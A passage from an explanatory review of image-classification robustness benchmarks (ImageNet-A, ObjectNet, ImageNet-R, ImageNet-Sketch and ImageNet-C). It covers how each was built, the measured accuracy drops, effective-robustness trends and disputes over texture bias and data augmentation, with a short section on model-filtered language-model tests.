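The ResNet-50's gain may overstate the effect, because its score on the whole photographs is zero by design and almost any change to them could only raise it. But ResNeXt-50, which was not used to filter the photographs, gained nearly as much, which suggests that most of the effect is real. The two EfficientNets gained less than half as much on average, perhaps because they already handled many of these backgrounds.

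Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network stretches each image to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues reduced the ResNet-50's input size so that the object stayed about as large as before, and accuracy was 16.94%. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest. Size mattered more for very small objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object took up between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame's length, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

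Object detectors give similar results without human help. A detector proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. Li and colleagues built detectors around existing classifiers and took the most confident detection as the answer. The one using ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the classifier alone on images of the same size. The best detector reached 53.95%.

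The centre zoom that Taesiri and colleagues tried on a ResNet-50 also raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69%. It helped every network trained only on ImageNet, but not CLIP, which had already recovered most of the lost accuracy. This pattern fits the idea that older networks failed on many ImageNet-A photographs because they could not pick out a small object. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that zooming may also have failed to help CLIP because CLIP needs some background to recognise an object and performs poorly on tight crops.

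Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that sorts each of a model's mistakes into the mildest category that fits. The categories include confusing two similar classes, naming a lookalike of an object that has no ImageNet class, and naming something that often appears with the true object. The program counts a mistake that fits no category as a severe failure. On the original validation set, when any correct label for an image is accepted, up to 85% of the best models' mistakes fit a category. On ImageNet-A, at most about half do.

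Part of this difference arises because ImageNet-A leaves out most of the classes that are easily confused. Such confusions explain at most 47% of the mistakes on living things in ImageNet-A, compared with up to 88% on the original set. Peychev's program attributes at most 6.2% of the mistakes on man-made objects to things that often appear together. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues because the two studies count different things. The program attributes a mistake to this cause only if the wrong answer is a class that often appears alongside the true one in ImageNet. A volcano does not usually appear with a stingray, so the program would not attribute that mistake to the background. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against the role of backgrounds.

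Backgrounds and object size do not explain all of ImageNet-A's difficulty. Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 photographs that a ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping, framed so that the object filled a normal share of the picture. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best network scored 49.57% on the full set. On ImageNet-A itself, Hendrycks and colleagues put their students' accuracy at about 90%. The ImageNet-A-Plus photographs that people found harder were also harder for the networks, so some of the remaining difficulty, for instance from odd poses or hidden parts, is common to both.

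### Effective robustness on a bent trend

On ImageNet-A, a single straight line is a poor baseline for effective robustness. It would run too high near the bend and too low at the top. Networks similar to a ResNet-50 would then seem fragile and the best networks robust, even if nobody had done anything to make them so. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the trend in two pieces, split at the ResNet-50's original accuracy x₀:

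logit β(x) = a₁ · logit(x) + b₁, if x < x₀

logit β(x) = a₂ · logit(x) + b₂, if x ≥ x₀

The two-piece fit describes the data points better, but neither piece is a good standard for measuring robustness. Below the breakpoint x₀, nearly every model performs close to chance, so it is hard to tell from the scores which of two weak models is more robust.

Above x₀ the line is so steep that a small error in a model's original accuracy causes a large error in its predicted ImageNet-A score. The 200 classes have 10,000 original validation images, so an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about half a point either way. With a slope of eight, that makes the predicted ImageNet-A score uncertain by about four points. On ImageNet-V2 the same error shifts the prediction by less than half a point. Small differences in training or scoring may matter just as much. Le Bras and colleagues and Li and colleagues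 each tested an EfficientNet-B7 with 84.4% accuracy on the original images, but one scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A and the other 38.1%.

The baseline also depends on how similar the ordinary models are to the filter. In the example with 1,000 photographs, a trend fitted to models similar to the filter would predict 0% for a model at 90%. The unrelated model would then have an effective robustness of +60 points, although it makes as many mistakes on the pool as they do. High effective robustness on ImageNet-A can therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that it fails on different photographs from a ResNet-50.

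### Filtered test sets in 2026

Researchers still use model errors to build tests, now mostly for language models and models that handle both text and images. Recent studies have found that results on these tests also depend on which model was used as the filter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, examined 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 could often pick the right answer without seeing the question, so Ovcharov removed the questions on which it did this reliably. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% from the answer options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%.

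The argument that filtering ImageNet-A removed images with simple clues applies only to clues that the filter model used. A stronger or different model may find others in the images that remain.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) compares how models rank on a popular set of exam questions and on the subset kept for MMLU-Pro, a harder version whose makers used a panel of models to filter the questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as with random subsets. But among pairs of one descendant of Llama-2-7b, a member of the filter panel, and one model unrelated to the panel, 315 changed order, compared with 34 to 44 for matched sets of questions. As on ImageNet-A, the scores were least informative for models close to chance and for relatives of a filter model.

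Filtering with several models and a milder rule should reduce the problem. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, ran four models from different companies on 2,200 candidate questions. It kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly, then reviewed these by hand. The four models still averaged about 36% on the kept questions, so this filter does not force any one model's score to zero.

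*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for such a bias. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which could give those families an advantage. Only two of the five, Claude and GPT, scored well above the comparison group. This is mildly reassuring, but those two may have scored well because they are safer, because of the filter, or both.

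## ObjectNet: varying background, rotation and viewpoint on purpose

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects in randomly chosen rooms, rotations and viewpoints. These instructions make the test set difficult, whereas ImageNet-A is difficult because it consists of images that two ResNet-50s misclassified. When ObjectNet came out in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet images of the same classes.

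The random choices remove clues that photographs on the web usually contain. Suppose that 90% of teapots and 10% of pillows in a collection are in kitchens. A classifier that uses only the room can tell teapots from pillows 90% of the time. If the photographers choose the room at random, the same classifier is right only half the time. Barbu and colleagues compare this to the controls in a scientific experiment, which stop people from solving a task through accidental correlations.

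### Collecting the photographs

Mechanical Turk workers took the pictures at home with their own phones. For each picture, an app assigned an object, one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. That makes 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation.

The app described nearly all the objects in words only, because a picture might have led workers to choose objects that looked like it. To show the rotation, it displayed a box with labels on its faces, such as "front" and "top" for a chair, and turned the box into position. The worker then lined up the real object with the box on the phone screen. Most workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

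The researchers collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and rejected about 48% of them. About 23% were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Another 20% came from centres where many workers shared rooms. Checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that hard but correct pictures would stay in. ImageNet's procedure makes such pictures less likely to be kept, because several hurried workers have to agree on each one.

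This left 50,000 images in 313 classes. The researchers had started with a list of 420 household objects and dropped 55 as unsuitable (for example, hard to move, unsafe or confusing) and 52 as too rare. Only 113 of the remaining classes match ImageNet's, because the list came from what people have at home. It has none of ImageNet's animals, and many of its ordinary objects, such as forks and scissors, have no ImageNet class.

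ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which helps people recognise copies in other datasets.

### A large drop on a straight trend

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). Better networks scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores did not narrow. The drop was about as large with five guesses per image as with one.

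Taori and colleagues later found that original accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy well, with an R² of 0.95 for a straight line on logit axes. The next table compares this trend with the bend on ImageNet-A, using scores from Taesiri and colleagues. The original scores cover all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Original images | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 14.2% |
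| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 36.2% |

The ImageNet-A scores are all close to zero and hardly distinguish the networks. On ObjectNet, the four networks rank in the same order as on the original images, and their scores span 22 points. A probit line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 predicts 27.3% for ResNet-18 and 29.8% for VGG-16, close to the measured scores. The line's offset is about −1.3, compared with −0.29 for ImageNet-V2. In the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues used, this lower offset means ObjectNet's images are much harder on average.

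A straight trend with a large drop shows that the images are hard for weak and strong networks alike. ImageNet-A's trend bends at the accuracy of the network used to filter its images, and networks above that accuracy improve very quickly. ObjectNet's trend has no such bend, so ordinary gains in accuracy close the gap only slowly. This also makes it a better baseline for effective robustness. But a straight trend doesn't show why the images are hard. ImageNet-V2's trend is even straighter, and most of its drop comes from how its makers matched annotators' votes.

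### How much each factor matters

Every ObjectNet image is labelled with its background room, rotation and viewpoint, so Barbu and colleagues could compare a ResNet-152's accuracy across the settings of each factor. They ranked the settings from best to worst for each class, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

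These figures probably overstate the effects, because chance alone produces a gap when the best and worst settings are picked by their results. The 113 shared classes have about 164 images each, or 41 per room. Suppose the network gets 29% of a class right, its average on ObjectNet, and the room makes no difference. Each room's measured accuracy would vary by about seven points by chance, and the best of the four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points on average. For the three viewpoints, the average gap from chance would be about ten points. Both gaps would be smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong. The reported gap for background is therefore weak evidence that the room matters, and the evidence for viewpoint is somewhat stronger. Rotation is the hardest to judge, because each class has only about three images per rotation.

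Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy returns to nearly its ImageNet level when only the settings that score highest are kept. But choosing settings by their scores favours images that the network happened to get right. A fairer test would choose the settings in advance, such as upright chairs in living rooms, or rank them on half of the images and measure accuracy on the other half.

Better evidence about rotation comes from outside ObjectNet, and it shows that even people find rotated objects harder to recognise at a glance. In an experiment described in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 98.9% of rotated objects when they had unlimited time. When they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they recognised 69.8% of the rotated objects, compared with 90.2% of the upright ones.

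The researchers also made a one-time exception to their ban on training with the dataset. They retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images and tested the model on the 113 shared classes.

| ObjectNet images per class used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets, compared with ten on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the controlled factors, not from peculiarities of the images that a network could quickly learn. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ResNet-152 had already been trained on these classes in ImageNet and had less to learn. Training on 64 images per class recovered 21 points, about half of the drop. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from features that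 ObjectNet's images share, such as the look of indoor phone pictures, although the network could also have learned to handle unusual angles.

### Borji's objection

In *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) and a longer paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Ali Borji argued that the test mixed two tasks, recognizing an object and picking it out from others in a scene. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a room with several things in it. A classifier has to give one answer for the whole picture, so it may correctly name an object other than the labeled one and be marked wrong.

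To separate the two tasks, Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with the same networks on whole images. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

Cropping gained only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, which leaves 25 to 35 points of the drop. Borji's own scores on whole images were lower than the published ones, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had combined predictions from several altered copies of each image. Their code was not available. Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 would remain, and agrees that ObjectNet is a hard test.

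These estimates compare cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet images. Cropping might raise accuracy on ImageNet too, and then more of the gap would remain. The cropping also relied on a person to find the object, which is part of the task the classifier failed at. When Taesiri and colleagues averaged a network's predictions over many enlarged crops, without knowing where the object was, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by three points for ViT-B/32 and fell by two for ResNet-50.

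Barbu and colleagues describe ObjectNet's objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, often on fairly plain backgrounds. Taesiri and colleagues used an object detector to count the objects in each image and found more in ObjectNet than in ImageNet, but the difference was much less clear than the one between ImageNet-A and ImageNet. They also found that ObjectNet's objects cluster strongly in the middle of the frame, which they attribute to the long, narrow shape of phone photographs. A network could therefore score higher on ObjectNet, as on ImageNet-A, just by learning to zoom in on the centre.

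Borji also found that some labels were wrong, including ones for a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and that some classes, such as bath towels and bed sheets, are easy to confuse. A few objects were recognisable only from the writing on them, and others were blurred, dark or mostly covered by a hand. Borji did not count these cases, but they can explain only a small part of the drop. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people who listed the objects in each picture were right about 95% of the time. That task is easier than naming the one labelled object, but a wrong label would usually still have counted as an error.

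### Testing people and networks on cropped images

Barbu and David Mayo, ObjectNet's two lead authors, later worked on *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), which cropped both test sets in the same way. The study used 50 images from each of 50 shared classes in both sets. Participants saw each image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then tried to pick the right class from a list of 50. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which most people recognise it.

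After the researchers removed faulty images and trials, 4,771 images and 200,382 answers remained. The two sets had nearly the same spread of difficulty for people, who were about equally accurate on both, but the networks' accuracy differed between them. The table groups the images by minimum viewing time and compares a ResNet-50 with CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
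|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

ResNet-50's gap grows from 14 points on the easiest images to 38 on the hardest. Clutter can't explain much of this, because the crops remove most of the surroundings in both sets. CLIP's gap stays below ten points at every viewing time, so the images are not hard for every kind of model.

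Two details of the experiment may affect these results. Mayo and colleagues used all 50 ImageNet validation images in each class, but picked only ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear. This probably removed some of the strangest views, which would make the networks' gap look smaller than it is. It may also be why people found the two sets equally hard, even though unusual poses slow them down. The researchers also adapted the ResNet-50, but not CLIP, to the 50 classes using ImageNet's training and validation sets. If the ResNet-50 trained on the validation images used in the test, its ImageNet scores are too high, which makes its gap look larger than it is.

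### Which causes the design can separate

Because the app chose the room, rotation and viewpoint at random, comparisons within ObjectNet can support causal claims. If a network recognises chairs less often from above than from the side, the viewpoint is probably the reason, since lighting, cameras and types of chair should be similar in both groups on average. The groups may still differ in other ways, because workers found some poses too hard to set up and the researchers rejected nearly half of the images after the app had assigned the settings. For the background, the app chose only the room. Workers decided where in the room to put the object and how much else to leave in view, so a small difference in accuracy between kitchens and bedrooms would not show that backgrounds are unimportant.

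The 40-to-45-point drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet comes from a different comparison, which was not randomised. People posted the Flickr photographs in ImageNet for others to see. ObjectNet's workers photographed objects they owned, often in poor indoor light, and were paid about $10 an hour. Their objects may be older, plainer or more varied than those on Flickr, and the workers themselves decided what counted as a tray, for example. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control an object's shape, texture or colour, and that people are more likely to hold some objects than others.

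The drop therefore shows that networks trained on ImageNet do badly on household photographs taken this way, but not how much of the drop comes from the three controlled factors. To find out, researchers could ask the same workers to photograph the same objects again, in their usual place and position and from an ordinary angle. The difference in accuracy between ImageNet and these ordinary photographs would measure the effect of the new source, and the rest of the drop would come from the controlled changes.

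## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings, sculptures and other renditions

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether a classifier trained on photographs can recognise the same classes in drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions. The shift is a change of medium, so a cartoon lighthouse may look nothing like a photographed one in colour or texture (the fine, repeating detail of a surface, such as fur or brick). A ResNet-50 recognises 92% of the original ImageNet images in ImageNet-R's 200 classes, but only 36% of the renditions.

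ImageNet has few renditions because its makers told annotators "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." People recognise renditions well, at least when they are simple drawings. In a 1988 experiment by Biederman and Ju, participants recognised line drawings of scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs.

### Collecting the renditions

ImageNet-Sketch comes from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019). For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name and kept only black-and-white results. They started with 100 images per class and manually deleted those that were irrelevant or belonged to a similar class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to match the original validation set's 50 per class, so some of the 50,000 images repeat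 the same sketch. AlexNet scored 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 56.5% on the original images.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) later introduced ImageNet-R. The team, which included several of ImageNet-A's makers, searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct renditions using a modified version of the ImageNet-V2 task. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed images with more than one label. The final dataset has 30,000 images.

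In the 2021 version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues explain why they used only 200 classes. Some classes, such as "triceratops", already have many renditions in ImageNet, while others, such as "radiator", rarely appear in art. Annotators would also have struggled to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-R is not independent of ImageNet-Sketch, because it includes sketches from that test set. It leaves out the mirrored copies, some all-black images and the "pirate ship" class, which Wang's team had collected incorrectly.

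ImageNet-R is almost certainly not adversarially filtered like ImageNet-A, although TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes it as containing only images that ResNet-50 models get wrong. The ImageNet-R paper mentions no such filter, and a ResNet-50 gets 36% of the images right, whereas even a retrained ResNet-50 scored only 2% on ImageNet-A. The catalogue's description may have come from its entry for ImageNet-A.

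### Which techniques help

Hendrycks and colleagues tried many of the same techniques on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet-A, and added a new one, DeepAugment. DeepAugment randomly damages a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, for example by setting weights to zero or switching their signs, and passes each training photograph through it. This distorts the photograph's colours and textures but usually leaves the object recognisable. The classifier trains on both the distorted and the clean photographs.

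The first seven rows of the table are for a ResNet-50.

| Network or method | Original images, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 points |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 points |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 points |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 points |
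| DeepAugment with AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 points |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 93.8% | 42.5% | 51.3 points |
| ResNeXt-101 with a billion Instagram images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 20.1 points |

Pretraining on Instagram images helped most by far, but people post many drawings and other renditions on Instagram, so the network may have already seen this kind of picture. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, whose makers excluded renditions, added only about one point. Among the ResNet-50s, the adversarially trained one had the smallest drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to renditions, but mainly because adversarial training lowered accuracy on the photographs by 17 points, and it lowered accuracy on the renditions too.

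Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection and calculated effective robustness, ρ. The next table compares their results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. For models trained on extra data, it gives the best result on each test set, so the two results may come from different models.

| Technique | ρ on ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | up to 29.1 points | up to 2.1 points |
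| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 22.7 points | −0.1 to 0.4 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 11.2 points | 0.3 points |

Extra training data did not always help. Several networks trained on 100 million Flickr images or on the full ImageNet collection had an effective robustness of about zero or less on ImageNet-R.

The adversarially trained network also had a relative robustness τ of 5.7 points, so it was more accurate on renditions than the same network without the technique. The previous table shows a loss instead, possibly because the network there differs in design and training method. The network with the high ρ also has feature denoising, a component that smooths its internal features. Such networks lose accuracy on ordinary photographs. Those in Taori's collection score between 65% and 68% on the full original validation set, compared with 78% for a standard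 ResNet-152.

The values on ImageNet-V2 are small partly because ordinary networks lose only about 12 points there, which leaves less to gain. Dividing by the expected drop gives a fairer comparison. DeepAugment with AugMix removes about a fifth of the ResNeXt-101's expected drop on ImageNet-R, but only about a fiftieth on ImageNet-V2. It also gives no effective robustness on ObjectNet. The technique seems to help with a kind of change that is present in renditions but largely absent from the other two test sets.

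### Do networks rely on texture?

Reliance on texture is the usual explanation for why networks misclassify renditions. Fur can help identify a dog in a photograph, but not in a bronze statue, so a network that relies on texture should do badly on renditions. Training that makes texture an unreliable cue should help. The same training would make little difference on ImageNet-V2, because its photographs have ordinary textures.

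The idea became popular through a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of chairs. Convolutional networks tended to name the class that matched the texture, while people tended to name the one that matched the shape.

Results on the two rendition sets fit this account:

- Wang and colleagues found that AlexNet mistook a sketch of an Afghan hound for a mop, with 74% confidence. They trained it not to rely on small patches of an image, and it then recognised the dog. Overall, though, this training raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only one point.
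- In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), researchers scrambled the textures of training images with random filters. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 10.3% to 18.1%. An AlexNet trained on images with the textures of artworks scored 17.6%.
- Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment worked about as well on ImageNet-R when they distorted the photographs with untrained, random networks.

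Random filters helped AlexNet about as much as style transfer did. Style transfer makes the training images look like paintings, so its benefit could come from exposing the classifier to an artistic medium. Random filters don't imitate any art form, which suggests that both methods help by disrupting the usual textures.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are generally less biased toward texture, and that replacing convolution with self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image, has little effect on this bias. Similarly, larger networks did better on ImageNet-R, and adding self-attention to a ResNet-50 hardly helped.

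The strongest evidence against the texture account comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in Geirhos's images covered the background as well as the object, and included colours and bits of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert's team removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the 3 × 3 shuffle, but only 28% with the 6 × 6 shuffle. People kept 76% with the 6 × 6 shuffle,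 and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%.

Shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, so a network that mainly used texture should have done much better on the fine grid. The experiment is weaker evidence that texture matters little. The researchers measured how much texture their filter removed and found that about half remained. They also used mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and such images may stay recognisable after losing one cue.

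The two sets of results are compatible if networks rely on small-scale detail, including both texture and the shapes of parts. A cartoonist changes both, and so do DeepAugment and style transfer. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch can't separate the effects of texture from those of part shape, and ImageNet-Sketch also removes colour. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neither a preference for shape nor a preference for texture reliably predicted how well a network generalises.

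### Why two groups disagreed about augmentation

Taori and colleagues concluded in 2020 that robustness techniques tested on artificially altered images offered "little to no improvement" on the natural shifts then available. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that ImageNet-R was clear evidence against the view that such techniques cannot help with natural shifts. Taori's claim was narrower and covered only existing techniques and test sets, but the two papers give different impressions of whether augmentation is worthwhile.

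Taori's team and Hendrycks's team agree about the measurements. Taori's team confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix works on ImageNet-R, and Hendrycks's team does not dispute the results on ImageNet-V2. Their disagreement about augmentation therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of test sets. The choice of metric hardly matters, because DeepAugment with AugMix improved a ResNet-50 by either team's measure. It raised accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points and left accuracy on original images almost unchanged (from 92.1% to 92.0%).

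The choice of metric matters more when judging larger networks. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as helpful because ResNet-152 scores 5.2 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, and its drop in accuracy from original images to renditions is four points smaller. Taori's team would first ask how much of this follows from ResNet-152's higher accuracy on original images. It gains 1.1 points there, which removes 14% of ResNet-50's errors because ResNet-50's error rate is only 7.9%. On renditions, the larger network removes only 8% of the errors. It is a better classifier, but these figures don't show that it is more robust.

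Both groups found some connection between robustness to artificial and natural shifts. Across all the models with robustness techniques or extra data, Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.35) between robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out models that used adversarial training or extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that every technique that helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. DeepAugment with AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error rate on these photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%.

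The same techniques helped very little on two other natural shifts. In one test, networks had to sort shop fronts from Google Street View into 20 types of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops misclassified 27.2% of new North American images and 56.7% of French ones. AugMix, the best technique, reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%, while style transfer and DeepAugment raised it slightly.

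The other set shows clothes at unusual sizes, from different viewpoints or partly hidden. The baseline scored 77.6 out of 100 on ordinary test images and 55.1 on the shifted ones. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised both scores by 3.2 points, so the gap stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as a gain in robustness, and Taori's way of judging robustness is similar.

The next table simplifies their results across five natural shifts.

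| Technique | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothes | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | helped | helped | helped | no clear help | not tested |
| Self-attention | helped | helped | no clear help | no clear help | not tested |
| Varied augmentation | helped | no clear help | helped | no clear help | no clear help |
| Pretraining on more data | helped | helped | no clear help | no clear help | not tested |

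No technique helped on every shift. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that researchers reached conflicting conclusions partly because they treated one test set as more important than the rest. Their results support this, since a researcher would recommend augmentation after testing only on ImageNet-R but not after testing only on the photos of French shops.

### What changes inside the network

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) studied how well networks keep classes apart internally. They examined fully connected layers, in which every unit receives a signal from every unit in the layer before. They recorded which connections carried an unusually large signal for each image, then calculated how often each connection did so for each class.

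Two classes are well separated if they use different connections. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single connection is

p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p and q are the shares of images in the two classes for which the connection carries a large signal. If these are 90% for penguins and 10% for cheeseburgers, the divergence is 1.76. If they are 60% and 40%, it is only 0.08.

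| Network | Average divergence between classes, ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 72% |

In all three networks, different classes use much more similar connections when the images are renditions. Khaitan and Banerjee also report that the pattern within each class becomes less consistent, but their figures show this only for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. In InceptionV3, the pattern becomes slightly more consistent.

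The mix of media may explain some of the lost separation between classes. An ImageNet-R class contains tattoos, toys and paintings, and if the network uses different connections for each medium, averaging over them makes the classes look more alike. Measuring each medium separately would test this. The method also doesn't yet cover convolutional or attention layers. In a ResNet-50, it covers only the final layer, which turns features into class scores, so the results can't show whether the earlier layers fail because of texture, the shapes of parts or colour.

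## ImageNet-C and video frames: altered versions of the same image

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust pair each shifted image with an unshifted version of the same scene. ImageNet-C adds computer-generated damage such as noise or fog, while the other two compare video frames from a fraction of a second apart. The object and the label stay the same within a pair, so if a network gets one image right and the other wrong, the change between them must have caused the error. In ImageNet-R, by contrast, a drawing of a dog differs from a photograph of one in colour, texture, outline and background, so a low score doesn't show which difference causes the errors.

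### How ImageNet-C scores a network

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions from four families, each at five strengths, to all 50,000 original validation images, which makes 3.75 million test images. Many of the corruptions imitate real faults, such as a moving camera or ice crystals on a lens.

The researchers ask others not to train networks on these corruptions, because the test should measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. They provide four other corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter. Taori and colleagues later trained ResNet-50s on some of the 15 corruptions and found that the networks mostly became robust only to the ones they were trained on.

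Some corruptions do more damage than others. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, for example. To make the error rates more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide them by AlexNet's. The corruption error of a network f on a corruption c is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the share of images that the network gets wrong and s runs over the five strengths. If AlexNet gets 80% wrong on average and another network 60%, the second network scores 75%. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores of a ResNet-50.

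| Family | Corruption error of a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80%, shot 82%, impulse 83% |
| Blur | defocus 75%, frosted glass 89%, motion 78%, zoom 80% |
| Weather | snow 78%, frost 75%, fog 66%, brightness 57% |
| Digital | contrast 71%, elastic stretching 85%, pixelation 77%, JPEG compression 77% |

The average of the 15 scores is 76.7%, but this partly reflects ResNet-50's higher accuracy on clean images. It gets 23.9% of them wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so it would score 55% on a corruption that had no effect at all. Its 57% for brightness is close to that. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

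relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ (E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)) / Σₛ (E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean))

ResNet-50 averages 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruptions barely changed between the two designs. Taori and colleagues' averages over more corruptions support this. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.6% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 41.6%, about 35 points each. On the probit scale, the drops are also nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.92. Some other designs did improve on AlexNet, such as DenseNet-121, which has a better relative score of 92.8% even though it is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images.

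### Why equal strengths are not comparable

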